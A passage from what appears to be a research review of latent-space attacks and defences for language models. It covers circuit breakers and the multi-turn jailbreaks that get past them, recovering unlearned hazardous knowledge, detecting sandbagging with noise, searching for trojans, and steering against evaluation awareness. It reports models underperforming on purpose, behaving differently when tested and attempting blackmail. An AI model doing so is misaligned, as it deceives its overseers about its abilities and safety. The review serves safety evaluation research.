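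The embedding attack succeeded on 2.5% of requests to the bent Mistral and 3.3% to the bent Llama 3. Given Schwinn and Geisler's re-evaluation, figures this low should be checked independently. Another result in the paper that reports them suggests the embedding search was weak. On a Mistral model with a different defence, GCG succeeded on 61.6% of requests and the embedding attack on 30.4%. Every GCG suffix is also a sequence of embeddings, so an unlimited embedding search over as many positions should do at least as well as GCG.

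Bending doesn't always make a model refuse either. When Yousefpour and colleagues forced a bent model to begin a harmful reply, it continued with random tokens. They also found that training the bent model on harmful data made it produce harmful content again.

Later variants use different targets. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) prunes strongly active abilities such as reasoning to find safety features in the model, then pulls activations towards those features. *TraceRouter* (2026) intervenes on the paths that carry harmful content through the model, and the paper compares this method to a "causal circuit breaker".

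### Conversations that avoid the circuit breaker

Zou and colleagues limited their claims to single-turn conversations, where the attacker sends one message. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, hired experienced testers to attack defended models through a chat interface. One target was Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 8B that combines circuit breakers with other controls on its representations. All of Zou and colleagues' prompt attacks had failed against it, but the testers succeeded on 70.4% of 240 requests. They also broke the rerouted Llama 3, taking an average of 13.9 minutes per successful attack. Up to three testers could spend up to 30 minutes each on a request, so their success rates aren't directly comparable with those of automated attacks.

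Automated conversations can also get past circuit breakers. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, tested Crescendo, which begins with innocuous questions and escalates gradually. It succeeded in 54.2% of attempts on the rerouted Llama 3, only slightly less often than on the original model. Circuit breakers may still be useful in conversations when combined with another defence. Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *D-Judge*, reword a model's replies to mislead the automated judge that guides many multi-turn attacks. They report that combining this with circuit breakers is more robust than either defence alone.

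Bullwinkel and colleagues also investigated why Crescendo gets past circuit breakers. They trained a probe to distinguish the rerouted model's activations on the circuit-breaker set from those on the retain set, which it did with 99.9% accuracy on single-turn examples. They then took five successful Crescendo conversations and ran the model on the same final harmful answer with increasing amounts of the preceding conversation included. As the context grew, the probe generally classified fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful. Pasting the whole conversation into one message gave nearly identical results, so the effect comes from the content of the context, not its division into turns.

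Five conversations are a small sample, but they are direct evidence against the premise that a harmful output has the same representation whatever attack produced it. Rerouting can interrupt a harmful answer only if the model's activations resemble those from the circuit-breaker set, and a gradual conversation seems to keep them closer to those from the retain set. This might also explain the latent attack's 83.02% success rate on the rerouted Mistral, since the attack pushes activations towards those of requests the model answers. Running Bullwinkel and colleagues' probe during the latent attack would test this explanation.

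### Behind an interface and with open weights

Users who can only send text to a model cannot edit its activations, so the 83.02% does not directly measure their chances of success. Resistance to known prompts stops those who copy jailbreaks from the internet and makes other attackers spend longer looking for a new one. The company running the model can use that time to spot repeated attempts, close accounts and retrain the model when a new jailbreak appears.

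Circuit breakers are not strong enough to rely on alone. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that prompts adapted to the defence reached a 100% attack success rate against it on HarmBench. The latent result also shows that the model can still produce the harmful answers and that only the defence keeps them from the user. A company should therefore keep its other safeguards, especially for information that would be dangerous if it leaked even once.

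When a model's weights are open, the defence is only as strong as its resistance to the easiest attack of any kind. Blocking most prompt attacks gives little protection if the same person can use a latent attack that works on 83% of requests, or retrain the model on harmful data. Anyone who wanted an undefended version of the models in the 2024 tests could also download the originals.

Rerouting does stop some simpler attempts. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tested it on a model that hides an ability unless the prompt contains a password. A fixed edit to the activations recovered 99% of the hidden ability without rerouting and none with it, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. The paper concludes that the ability was still present but gated, and its claim covers only the fixed edits it tested. An attacker could try other edits, and a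 developer can't withdraw published weights if one works.

Rerouting in an open model mainly benefits businesses that build products on the model, because their customers only send text and have no access to the weights.

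## Using latent perturbations to find hidden behaviour

A fixed edit to the activations of the password-locked model in the previous section recovered an ability that ordinary tests would have missed. Testers would like to find hidden behaviour this way even when they don't know what to look for. A model might retain knowledge that unlearning failed to remove, withhold an ability during tests, contain a trojan, or behave well only because it detects a test.

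When a tester adds a vector to a model's activations and the model then attempts blackmail, the tester needs to know whether the vector exposed an existing disposition or created the behaviour. This distinction doesn't matter to an attacker who only wants the model to write a phishing email. The problem is much smaller when testing for abilities, such as knowledge of biology, because damaging a model can make it misbehave but can't give it knowledge it lacks.

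### Knowledge that survived unlearning

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested whether unlearning removes hazardous knowledge or only blocks access to it. The study compared three versions of Zephyr 7B. The first was trained with RMU, which scrambles activations on hazardous text, and the second with NPO, which trains the model away from hazardous answers. The third was trained with DPO to refuse, as a comparison with ordinary safety training.

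They ran the original model and each altered one on questions that GPT-4 had written from hazardous documents, and took the difference between the two models' average outputs at each layer as a direction. They then ablated these directions while the altered model answered 1,273 multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. They also tried a text prefix optimised on six of the benchmark's questions.

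| | Original | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, no attack | 64.4% | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Biology, directions ablated | – | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Biology, text prefix | – | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| General knowledge, no attack | 58.1% | 57.1% | 52.1% | 49.7% |
| General knowledge, directions ablated | – | 57.3% | 45.6% | 46.7% |

The RMU result is very strong evidence that the model still had much of the knowledge. Guessing would give about 318 correct answers, plus or minus 15 or so, and the model gave about 824. The directions are averages over other questions, so they can't contain the answers to these. Arditi and Chughtai had separately ablated a single direction in an RMU model and reached 54.2%, so at least two groups recovered much of the knowledge this way.

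The results for NPO are harder to interpret. Ablation lowered that model's general knowledge score by 6.5 points, so it may have damaged some of the hazardous knowledge while exposing the rest. Łucki and colleagues see NPO's resistance as a sign of deeper unlearning, but a better perturbation might recover more of the hazardous knowledge.

The multiple-choice scores also overstate how useful the recovered knowledge would be. RMU makes a model write gibberish when it detects a hazardous topic, and the best text prefixes didn't always fix this, so the model could choose the right option and still be unable to discuss the topic.

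### Adding noise to a model that underperforms on purpose

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) proposed detecting it by adding noise to the model. Noise should lower the score of a model that is already performing as well as it can. If the model is sandbagging, the noise may disrupt the sandbagging before it disrupts the ability, which would raise the score.

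They added the noise to the weights, which changes activations indirectly, as quantisation does. For each test they tried five random draws at about 100 strengths and calculated an improvement ratio:

φ = (best accuracy with noise) / (accuracy without noise)

Some models had instructions to answer badly. Two others had been trained to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. Mistral Large had instructions to do its best, but it also found a developer's note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well at maths. Each control was the same model with a normal prompt, the password, or a note saying poor performance would be penalised.

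| Model and test | Cause of underperformance | φ, control | φ, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, general knowledge | Instruction | 1.06 | 1.52 |
| Llama 3 8B, school maths | Instruction | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| Phi-3-medium, school science | Instruction | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, school maths | Missing password | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large, school maths | Developer's note | 1.08 | 1.52 |

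The ratio rose more for the sandbagging version in every comparison they ran, but its size is a poor measure of how much ability the noise recovered. A model that already scores 90% can't have a ratio above 1.11, while a model that scores 5% has plenty of room to improve. On multiple-choice questions, noise can also raise a very low score just by making the model guess. Phi-3-medium's ratio of 10.29 means that its score without noise was below 10%, so random guessing among four options would have produced a ratio of at least 2.5. (A score that far below chance already suggests that the model can identify the right answers, since it avoids them so reliably.)

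The maths results don't have this problem, because a model that guesses a number will almost never be right. On 30 problems, Mistral Large scored 66.6% without noise and 100% with two of the noise settings. Without noise, the model often mentioned the risk to its deployment in its reasoning, but it never mentioned the note in the two perfect runs. The noise therefore recovered the ability, perhaps by making the model overlook the note. These results don't show what the model would do if it noticed the note and had some other reason to answer correctly.

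A small reproduction, *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, found the same effect in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model had been told to do badly at maths, and it usually did so by skipping its working and guessing. Accuracy under noise closely tracked how often the model skipped its working and guessed. In that experiment, the noise mostly had to get the model to show its working again, which is much easier than correcting a subtle error planted in a long solution.

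### Sandbagging that noise failed to expose

Adding noise to the activations has worked less well on models trained to hide an ability. Roger (2025), in *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, told Qwen 2.5 7B to answer like a toddler who is bad at counting. Noise clearly helped it answer arithmetic questions correctly when it answered immediately, and helped moderately when it reasoned first. He then tested a password-locked maths model on 32 harder problems. Noise did not improve its answers when it always chose its most probable token, and with random sampling even the best of 100 noise vectors improved them only slightly.

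Searching for better vectors may reveal more hidden behaviour. A commenter on Roger's post reported using MELBO to raise a password-locked model's maths score from 3% to 23%. MELBO looks for vectors that have a large effect on later activations, and it doesn't need examples of correct answers.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test run by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. A red team built five models, two of which sandbagged, and a blue team had to identify which ones did. The blue team classified one of the five correctly at first, and two of the five once it was allowed to train the models. After the game, when everyone knew the answers, the researchers tried adding noise to the models' weights.

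The average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where it performed well. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018), but the two groups overlapped heavily, with spreads of 0.116 and 0.076. If those spreads are standard deviations and the ratios are roughly normal, a random sandbagging task would have a higher ratio than a random task from the other group only about two times in three. For models that were merely told to sandbag, the same researchers typically saw ratios of about 2.

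Fine-tuning on a single correct example restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, so they had the ability all along and noise had missed it. One possible reason is that a model told to answer badly has to follow an extra instruction, which noise can disrupt, while one of the red team's models had learned to copy the output probabilities of a weaker model and may have had no separate step to disrupt. Fine-tuning also sometimes raised the scores of honest models, so a higher score after fine-tuning is not clear evidence of sandbagging.

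Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, were more careful in choosing what to disrupt. They ran four models with instructions to answer honestly and then with incentives to answer wrongly, and measured how strongly the outputs of different attention heads varied together. When the models had incentives to answer wrongly, heads that normally worked as a group became less connected. They switched off the heads that had lost the most connections within their group.

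Switching off the chosen heads recovered more accuracy, on average, than switching off random heads, for every model and every method of grouping the heads. The random sets were the same size, and some also matched the chosen heads by layer or by number of connections. Accuracy under honest instructions never fell by more than 1.25 points. However, choosing the heads this way requires a condition in which the model is known to be answering honestly, which a tester who suspects an unfamiliar model of sandbagging may not have.

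A model could also learn to recognise the noise. *Language Models Recognize Dropout and Gaussian Noise Applied to Their Activations* reports that some models can tell dropout from Gaussian noise, though they apparently encountered neither in training. Dropout sets random coordinates to zero and is common during training, so the main concern in the paper is that a model could use dropout to infer that it is being trained. The same ability might let a sandbagging model recognise a noise test, although the paper describes the signal as fairly easy to remove.

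### Looking for a trojan without its trigger

The evidence that latent search can find trojans is much weaker. LAT can weaken a trojan without using its trigger, but Sheshadri and colleagues gave their adversary the harmful replies as a target. A tester looking for an unknown trojan would know neither the trigger nor the behaviour it causes.

Some evidence suggests that the search could work. *Interim research report: mechanisms of awareness* found that a single steering vector could reproduce a planted backdoor that made a model take risks. If other backdoors are as simple, adding one vector may be enough to move a model from its normal state to the triggered one. But training a vector to reproduce a known backdoor is much easier than finding an unknown one.

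Random noise is especially unlikely to set off a trojan, because that requires imitating a particular signal. Noise large enough to move an activation far along one direction may make the model's output incoherent first. This might also explain why noise has worked better on sandbagging, where many different disturbances could stop a model from following an instruction to underperform.

The tester would then have to distinguish the planted behaviour from the other strange text a perturbed model writes. The trojans that Casper and colleagues planted, for example, produced nonsense sentences. If one vector produced the same unusual sentence after hundreds of different prompts, without having been optimised for it, the sentence probably came from training. Nonsense that changed each time would be better explained by ordinary damage from the perturbation.

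Comparing two models may be easier. A comment on Roger's post describes *Poser*, a 2024 study by Clymer, Juang and Field. Testers had to tell which of two models had been fine-tuned to be misaligned, using only inputs on which both gave the same output. Perturbing the models was the most effective strategy they tried. This is evidence that perturbations can expose a difference that ordinary outputs conceal, but the method required a second model for comparison, and the study didn't involve recovering a trigger.

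Roger also suggests skipping the identification step. A developer could perturb a model at random, collect any outputs that look seriously misaligned, and train the model against them with the perturbations still in place. If the outputs came from a real trojan, this training might weaken the trojan even though nobody had identified it. Roger proposes this as a direction for research and does not test it.

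### Suppressing the recognition of a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only because of this recognition will seem safer in a safety test than it is. Some developers therefore try to suppress the recognition inside the model and rerun the test.

*Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in 2025. Anthropic used sparse autoencoder features related to evaluations, and vectors made by contrasting statements that a scenario was real with statements that it was fictional. The steering reduced how often the model said it was being tested and sometimes increased the rate of misaligned responses.

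In the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic reported "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. Other evaluations changed little. Mowshowitz adds that steering made the model mention tests less often but had little effect on its unspoken recognition of them. If so, the experiment could have underestimated how much the model's good behaviour depends on recognising a test.

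Anthropic gives two interpretations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than the normal tests suggest. Alternatively, the model may recognise misuse partly by wondering whether a request is a test, which it would also do with real users. In that case, steering removed a useful defence, and the increase overstates the danger in normal use.

Researchers can test the method on models whose true behaviour they know. Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, during evaluations but not in deployment. A steering vector made the model behave during evaluations as it did in deployment. This is good evidence that suppressing test recognition can work. But a vector that merely disrupted the model's coding habits might also remove these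 optional labels, so the comparison with random vectors is especially important here.

The most serious challenge comes from a UK AI Security Institute team that repeated Anthropic's method on GLM-5, an open model. This account relies on Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary of the team's post. The team used a scenario where the model could blackmail someone. As a control, they made a vector from two sentences about placing a book on the top or bottom shelf.

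The book vector changed the blackmail rate by about as much as a vector built to suppress test recognition. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led to no blackmail and frequent remarks that the scenario was a test. The effects also didn't grow steadily with steering strength.

General damage is an unlikely explanation, because it should have had similar effects in both directions. The book vector may instead happen to overlap with the model's representation of tests. The difference between the model's activations on two sentences includes everything that distinguishes them, and with only one pair, irrelevant differences can't average out. Measuring the angle between the book vector and the test-recognition vector would be a simple first check. According to Smith, the team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably revealed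 real changes in behaviour during tests, but wants more work before anyone relies on them.

Using more pairs doesn't remove the problem if the concept itself has other associations. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* used 270 pairs to steer a Qwen model towards believing that either software or a person would grade its work. In scenarios about murder and corporate espionage, steering towards software made the model more misaligned and steering towards a person made it less so. The blackmail scenario showed only a slight improvement, which came from steering towards software. A commenter on the post suggests that Qwen associates the word "human" with honest and cooperative behaviour. If so, the vector would change the model's behaviour even if it didn't change its beliefs about who was grading.

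### Did the perturbation reveal the behaviour or create it?

A vector can create bad behaviour. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes vectors built from a narrow task that make models misaligned on a wide range of unrelated topics. The harmful replies were more coherent than those produced by fine-tuning on such a task, so fluent text does not prove that a perturbation has revealed behaviour the model already had.

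Experimenters usually begin with random vectors of the same length. If random vectors produce the behaviour as often, the chosen direction has no special role. One random vector is not enough, however. If the chosen vector were no different from K random ones, it would still have the largest effect with probability

1 / (K + 1)

A vector that is no better than random will beat one random vector half the time, and will beat all of five random vectors 17% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 19 random vectors. Niyigaba and colleagues drew 20 random sets of heads for each kind of control, which would be enough if the chosen heads beat every set, but they report a comparison with the average set.

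*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a study of steering in story writing, shows how misleading one random vector can be. Its random direction lowered the study's measure of social events by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at twice that strength. The chosen direction had much larger effects, so the conclusion still held. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), five random vectors gave very similar baselines, and one standardised effect stayed between 4.84 and 5.06 with all five. The number of random vectors an experiment needs depends on how much their effects differ, and an experimenter can find this out only by trying several.

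Random vectors are also an easy control to beat. Vectors made from unrelated sentences, like the book vector, are harder to beat because they follow differences that the model actually represents. A third option is to build the control from the same pairs as the real vector, but randomly swap the two sides of some pairs before averaging. This is meant to keep the subject matter and remove the contrast, but some of the contrast can remain. If every pair differed by the same vector, random swapping would produce a shorter version of that vector or its reverse, and rescaling would restore its length. *SteerCheck* (2026) measures how much of the original direction remains in such controls.

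A vector can also bias the model's answers in ways unrelated to its intended meaning. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) added concept vectors to Claude Opus 4.1's activations to see whether it would report noticing them. If a vector had made the model say yes to everything, the model would have appeared to notice it. The researchers therefore added the same vectors during unrelated questions to which the model normally answered no, and found no increase in yes answers. A similar check for test recognition would apply the vector during ordinary requests and see whether the model became generally more compliant.

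Using one perturbation for many prompts guards against answer-forcing. The recovery of unlearned biology and the noise tests for sandbagging both pass this check, because the same directions or the same noise were used on a whole set of questions. Steering against test recognition also passes, but this is weaker evidence, because one vector can make the model generally more willing to do harm, as the emergent misalignment vectors did, even though it can't tailor the details of a blackmail plan to each new scenario.

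Information that the model could not have produced by chance is much better evidence. Examples include correct answers to hundreds of biology questions and solutions to maths problems. Roger found a case that involves the model's reasons instead of its abilities. In a set of worked examples, a square marked each correct answer, and Qwen then chose the marked answer to a new question even though it was wrong. When asked why, it usually didn't mention the square. Noise made it mention the square more often, and it never mentioned one in a version of the experiment without squares, so that detail must have come from the prompt and not from the noise.

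Unlike the square, the content of a blackmail threat gives no clue to where the behaviour came from, because anyone can write such a threat, including a model with no disposition to carry it out. The evidence from steering against test recognition is therefore much weaker than the evidence about unlearned knowledge, even where the change in behaviour is large.

The remaining check is to look for an ordinary input that has the same effect as the perturbation. For unlearned biology, the optimised text prefix restored the RMU model's accuracy to 53.9%, but the prefix was not really an ordinary input. For the locked models, the password has the same effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model with a planted habit of writing a marker when it detected a test. An ordinary sentence in the system prompt, saying that the scenario was not an evaluation,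 reduced the marker's rate to nearly zero on every dataset. Steering vectors were less effective than this sentence. Telling the model that it was deployed also had a much weaker effect, possibly because a deployed model can still be under evaluation.

A sentence like that may not work on a model that has learned to disregard such claims. For Claude, testers could instead rewrite the misuse scenarios until the unsteered model no longer treated them as tests, then check whether it complied as often as the steered model had. If it still refused, the steering probably weakened a safeguard that would also apply to real users.

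## Whether latent robustness predicts resistance to jailbreak prompts

Testers can look for an ordinary input to match each perturbation, but only one behaviour at a time. It would be more useful to know whether models that withstand latent attacks also tend to withstand jailbreak prompts. Researchers have attacked many models in both ways to see whether the same ones fail. They have also studied how jailbreak prompts change a model's activations, which could show whether prompts and latent attacks work through the same mechanism.

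### Attacking the same models with prompts and with tampering

Che and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They used eight unlearning methods to train Llama 3 8B to forget hazardous biology, and saved eight checkpoints from each method. They added one published model, for a total of 65 models. They attacked every model in 11 ways and recorded how much each attack raised the model's score on a multiple-choice biology exam.

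Five of the attacks changed the prompt. Four were GCG, AutoPrompt, PAIR and BEAST (another search for token strings), and for the fifth the researchers wrote an introduction to the exam by hand. The other six were model tampering attacks. One perturbed the embeddings, one perturbed the activations, and one pruned the model (deleted its least important weights). The remaining three fine-tuned the model, one on encyclopedia text and two on biology.

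Che and colleagues limited the length of each embedding or latent perturbation and applied it only to the standard line that introduces the exam questions. They optimised these universal perturbations on 64 questions that they left out of the test.

The prompt attacks in this comparison were also universal, which weakened some of them. PAIR, for example, had to find a single suffix for all the questions instead of rewriting each one. A real attacker has no such restriction, and so can probably use a stronger prompt attack than any tested here.

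### Predicting the best prompt attack

The table compares each kind of tampering with the best of the five prompt attacks on each model. The correlations give more weight to models that had unlearned the biology without losing general ability. The third column appears to show the share of models on which tampering did at least as well as the best prompt attack. These figures come from a vendor's summary of the study, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*. The 98% does agree with the 64 of 65 models that Che and colleagues report.

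| Tampering attack | Correlation with best prompt attack | At least as strong | Average relative strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding perturbation | 0.58 | 54% | 0.99× |
| Latent perturbation | 0.66 | 72% | 2.94× |
| Pruning | 0.87 | 20% | 0.17× |
| Fine-tuning on encyclopedia text | 0.84 | 51% | 1.72× |
| Fine-tuning on biology (better of two) | −0.16 | 98% | 8.12× |

The latent attack's correlation of 0.66 means that it accounts for about 44% of the variation in how well the best prompt attack worked. Pruning accounts for about 76% and fine-tuning on encyclopedia text for about 71%, although neither searches for a failure.

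A weak attack can still predict which models are vulnerable to jailbreak prompts. Pruning raised exam scores much less than the best prompt attack did, but it raised them most on the models that prompts could also break. Fine-tuning on biology matched or beat the best prompt attack on all but one model, so it gives a cautious estimate of the worst a prompt could do. However, its success was almost unrelated to which models the prompts broke.

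The latent attack was neither the best predictor nor the most cautious estimate. If the second-hand figures are right, at least one prompt did better than the latent attack on 28% of the models.

Che and colleagues don't formally test the correlations for significance, because the 65 models are not independent. Eight checkpoints from one training run have a lot in common, so the study is closer to a comparison of eight methods. Differences in how much the checkpoints forgot could explain some of the agreement between attacks, because a checkpoint that has forgotten little leaves little for any attack to recover. They can't be the main explanation, because fine-tuning on biology would then correlate with the prompt attacks too, and it doesn't.

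### How many kinds of robustness are there?

Che and colleagues also argue that robustness to all 11 attacks depends on a few underlying factors. They took each model's score gain under each attack and used principal component analysis to find the combinations of attacks that account for most of the variation. Three components explained 89% of it. They take this as a sign that different attacks exploit related mechanisms.

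The finding that three components explain 89% of the variation is less impressive than it looks, because the paper describes centring the columns but not putting them on the same scale. Suppose the gains had a standard deviation of 15 points for the two kinds of biology fine-tuning and 3 points for each of the other nine attacks, and all 11 were unrelated. Three components would still explain 86% of the variation. In the real data, the first component mostly separated biology fine-tuning from the other attacks.

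The correlations between pairs of attacks are better evidence. Prompt attacks correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97, while tampering attacks generally correlated less well, both with prompt attacks and with each other. The success of one prompt attack was therefore the best predictor of the success of another.

Tampering attacks can still help predict the worst result from any prompt attack. When Che and colleagues used four attacks to make this prediction, allowing tampering attacks among the four improved it from 0.77 to 0.83. (The main text labels this figure r, while an appendix describes a gain of similar size in R².) Their five best sets of three attacks for this purpose all include a tampering attack, and two include the embedding attack, but none includes the latent attack. Tampering attacks did not consistently improve predictions for the average prompt attack.

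### A prompt attack the researchers had not seen

The prompt attacks in this study stand in for jailbreaks that nobody has discovered yet, but GCG and PAIR are well known. The UK AI Security Institute therefore contributed a proprietary attack that only its own staff on the project could see. The correlations were weaker for this attack. Che and colleagues report that pruning and fine-tuning on encyclopedia text still predicted its success, but do not claim this for the embedding and latent attacks. Fine-tuning on biology matched or beat the institute's attack on 60 of the 65 models.

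The institute also tested the models' dangerous biological knowledge with its own exam. After accounting for each model's ordinary exam score, the researchers found that gains from tampering on the original exam were only weakly related to results on the institute's exam. Pruning and fine-tuning on encyclopedia text were again the exceptions. The knowledge a latent attack recovers on one exam may therefore poorly predict what a model can do on another.

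### Nine models trained to refuse

A smaller experiment by Che and colleagues is more relevant to jailbreaks, which usually have to overcome a refusal. They measured how much each attack increased compliance with harmful requests in nine existing versions of Llama 3 8B. These were the original chat model, seven versions with further safety training (including a rerouted one and one trained with LAT), and one trained to comply with everything.

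They found no clear correlation between tampering and the five prompt attacks. But with nine models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the 5% level, so they could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The model trained to comply with everything also complicates the comparison, because an attack can hardly increase its compliance. Three components explained 96% of the variation this time, but nine rows of centred data can vary in only eight independent ways.

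The success of tampering did correlate with the success of Cascade, a proprietary attack from Haize Labs that works over several turns of conversation. Cascade was stronger than the other prompt attacks, and evaluators would most like to predict how well new, stronger attacks will work. But the result comes from the same nine models, and it isn't clear why tampering should predict the success of attacks over several turns better than the success of single prompts.

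### Defences that stop prompts but not tampering

Some defences did much better against prompts than against tampering. The table gives biology exam scores for the best checkpoint from five of the unlearning methods. ELM trains a model to imitate one that doesn't know the subject, and TAR trains it to withstand simulated fine-tuning attacks. MT-Bench scores are out of 1.

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | MT-Bench |
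|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RMU with LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.71 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Rerouting had the best result on the summary measure of unlearning, at 0.96 out of 1. The best prompt attack raised the rerouted model's score by only two points, while the best tampering attack raised it by 40. The small gain from prompts may not be recovered knowledge, since a prompt also raised the score of the original model, which had not undergone unlearning, by five points. A company that tested only with prompts could reasonably have concluded that the hazardous knowledge was gone.

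The 66% in the tampering column comes from the best of six attacks, usually fine-tuning, so it does not measure how well a latent attack would work. Piras and colleagues tested this directly on a rerouted Mistral model, where their latent attack usually succeeded and GCG almost never did.

Adding LAT to RMU made almost no difference here. The best prompt attack gained 7 points with LAT and 8 without it, and the best tampering attack gained 32 points with LAT and 31 without it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that LAT made unlearned knowledge somewhat harder to recover by retraining, but they used different models and settings.

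### Embedding attacks as a cheap proxy

Even an imperfect prediction can be useful if it takes much less computation than testing the model with jailbreak prompts. Che and colleagues needed 1,200 passes through the model for a latent attack and at least 5,130 for GCG. But a latent attack doesn't always take less computation, since BEAST needed only 630 passes and the hand-written prompt needed none.

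In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) tested how well quick attacks predict the results of attacks that take much more compute. They used 33 open models and 300 harmful requests, with 727 versions of each request drawn from six prompt attacks, for over seven million attempts in total. They counted an attack on a request as successful if any version worked. Two judge models had to agree that a reply was harmful, which limits how much so many attempts inflate the success rate.

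On one high-end graphics processor, the full set of attacks took 1,731 seconds per request, or about six days per model. The embedding attack took about 5 seconds per request, or 25 minutes per model. Beyer and colleagues also tried prefilling and, separately, sending the plain request. Each took about a second.

Across model families, ranking the models by their responses to plain requests gave almost the same order as ranking them by the compute-intensive attacks, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The other two proxies, the embedding attack and prefilling, had correlations of 0.90 and 0.79. The 0.90 is almost certainly for the embedding attack, because Beyer and colleagues describe prefilling as generally the weakest of the three.

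How often models refused plain requests therefore ranked their robustness better than an attack on their embeddings did. This makes the embedding attack's correlation harder to interpret. Models with more thorough safety training probably do better on most tests, so two tests can agree closely without sharing a mechanism. Researchers could test whether latent attacks add predictive information by taking models that refuse plain requests equally often and checking whether the latent attack still predicts which ones a jailbreak will break.

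The embedding attack predicted the actual success rate better than plain requests did, with a linear correlation of 0.87, whereas plain requests mostly predicted the models' order. It also ranked models better when the researchers used fewer than 50 requests. Most of the models answered under 5% of plain requests, and such low rates are hard to measure with a short list. If a model answers 1% of them, a tester who sends 50 will see no failures about 61% of the time. With 300 requests, that falls to about 5%. Beyer and colleagues expect that testers will need longer lists as models become more robust, which would make the embedding attack more useful.

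Developers could also use these proxies during training to choose a few promising checkpoints, then run the full set of attacks only on those. When Beyer and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers for different numbers of steps, all three proxies tracked the success of the compute-intensive attacks fairly well.

The proxy works less well if the defence has trained against it. PAIR, for example, still worked on most requests to the Mistral model that Xhonneux and colleagues had trained on embedding attacks. A proxy also needs a competent search for attacks, as the re-evaluation of circuit breakers showed. About a third of the 33 models were Llama 3 checkpoints that Beyer and colleagues trained themselves, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests.

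### What a jailbreak prompt does to activations

If jailbreak prompts move activations the way latent attacks do, there is more reason to expect a defence against one to help against the other. Arditi and colleagues found an example in a GCG suffix that made a small Qwen model comply with harmful requests. The suffix greatly reduced the activations' alignment with the refusal direction, to about the level of harmless requests, while a random suffix of the same length did not. Attention heads that normally contribute to the refusal direction shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. The suffix therefore had roughly the same effect as directional ablation, although this result comes from only one suffix on one model.

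Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, compared many more jailbreaks. They used 25 types and 352 harmful requests on four chat models, which are now old: two sizes of Vicuna, Qwen 1.5 14B and MPT 7B. For each effective type, they computed a jailbreak vector from the activations at the last token of the instruction:

v = mean of [h(request with jailbreak) − h(request alone)]

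The vectors for different jailbreaks mostly had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, whereas the similarity between random vectors would be close to zero. The vectors for GCG suffixes, which are meaningless strings that differ from request to request, were also similar to the others.

Similar vectors could still have different effects, so Ball and colleagues tested them by steering. They took successful examples of each jailbreak and subtracted one vector at a time while the model ran. With every vector, the average success rate across jailbreaks fell from 100% to under 14%, and in most cases to under 5%. Subtracting a random vector of the same length lowered it to between 57% and 71%, partly because the model produced broken replies.

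Conversely, adding the vectors to plain harmful requests made the models more likely to comply. They complied with 27% to 93% of requests, depending on the model and the vector, compared with 0% to 19% for a random vector. On Qwen, the vector computed from GCG suffixes worked on 93% of the requests in a small test set, while the suffixes had worked on 59% of the full set.

This is good evidence that a jailbreak prompt can produce a shift that also works as a latent attack. It doesn't show that prompts can reproduce every latent attack. Steering can shift the activations directly at each new token of the reply, while a prompt affects those tokens only through attention.

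The common component may also have less to do with refusal than it seems. Each jailbreak lengthened the request by surrounding it with other text, so every vector includes that difference from the plain request. Random vectors don't control for this. The 25 types included some harmless-looking templates, such as one that only asks the model to begin with "Hello!", and vectors built from these would have been a stricter control.

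### Jailbreaks that leave the direction mostly intact

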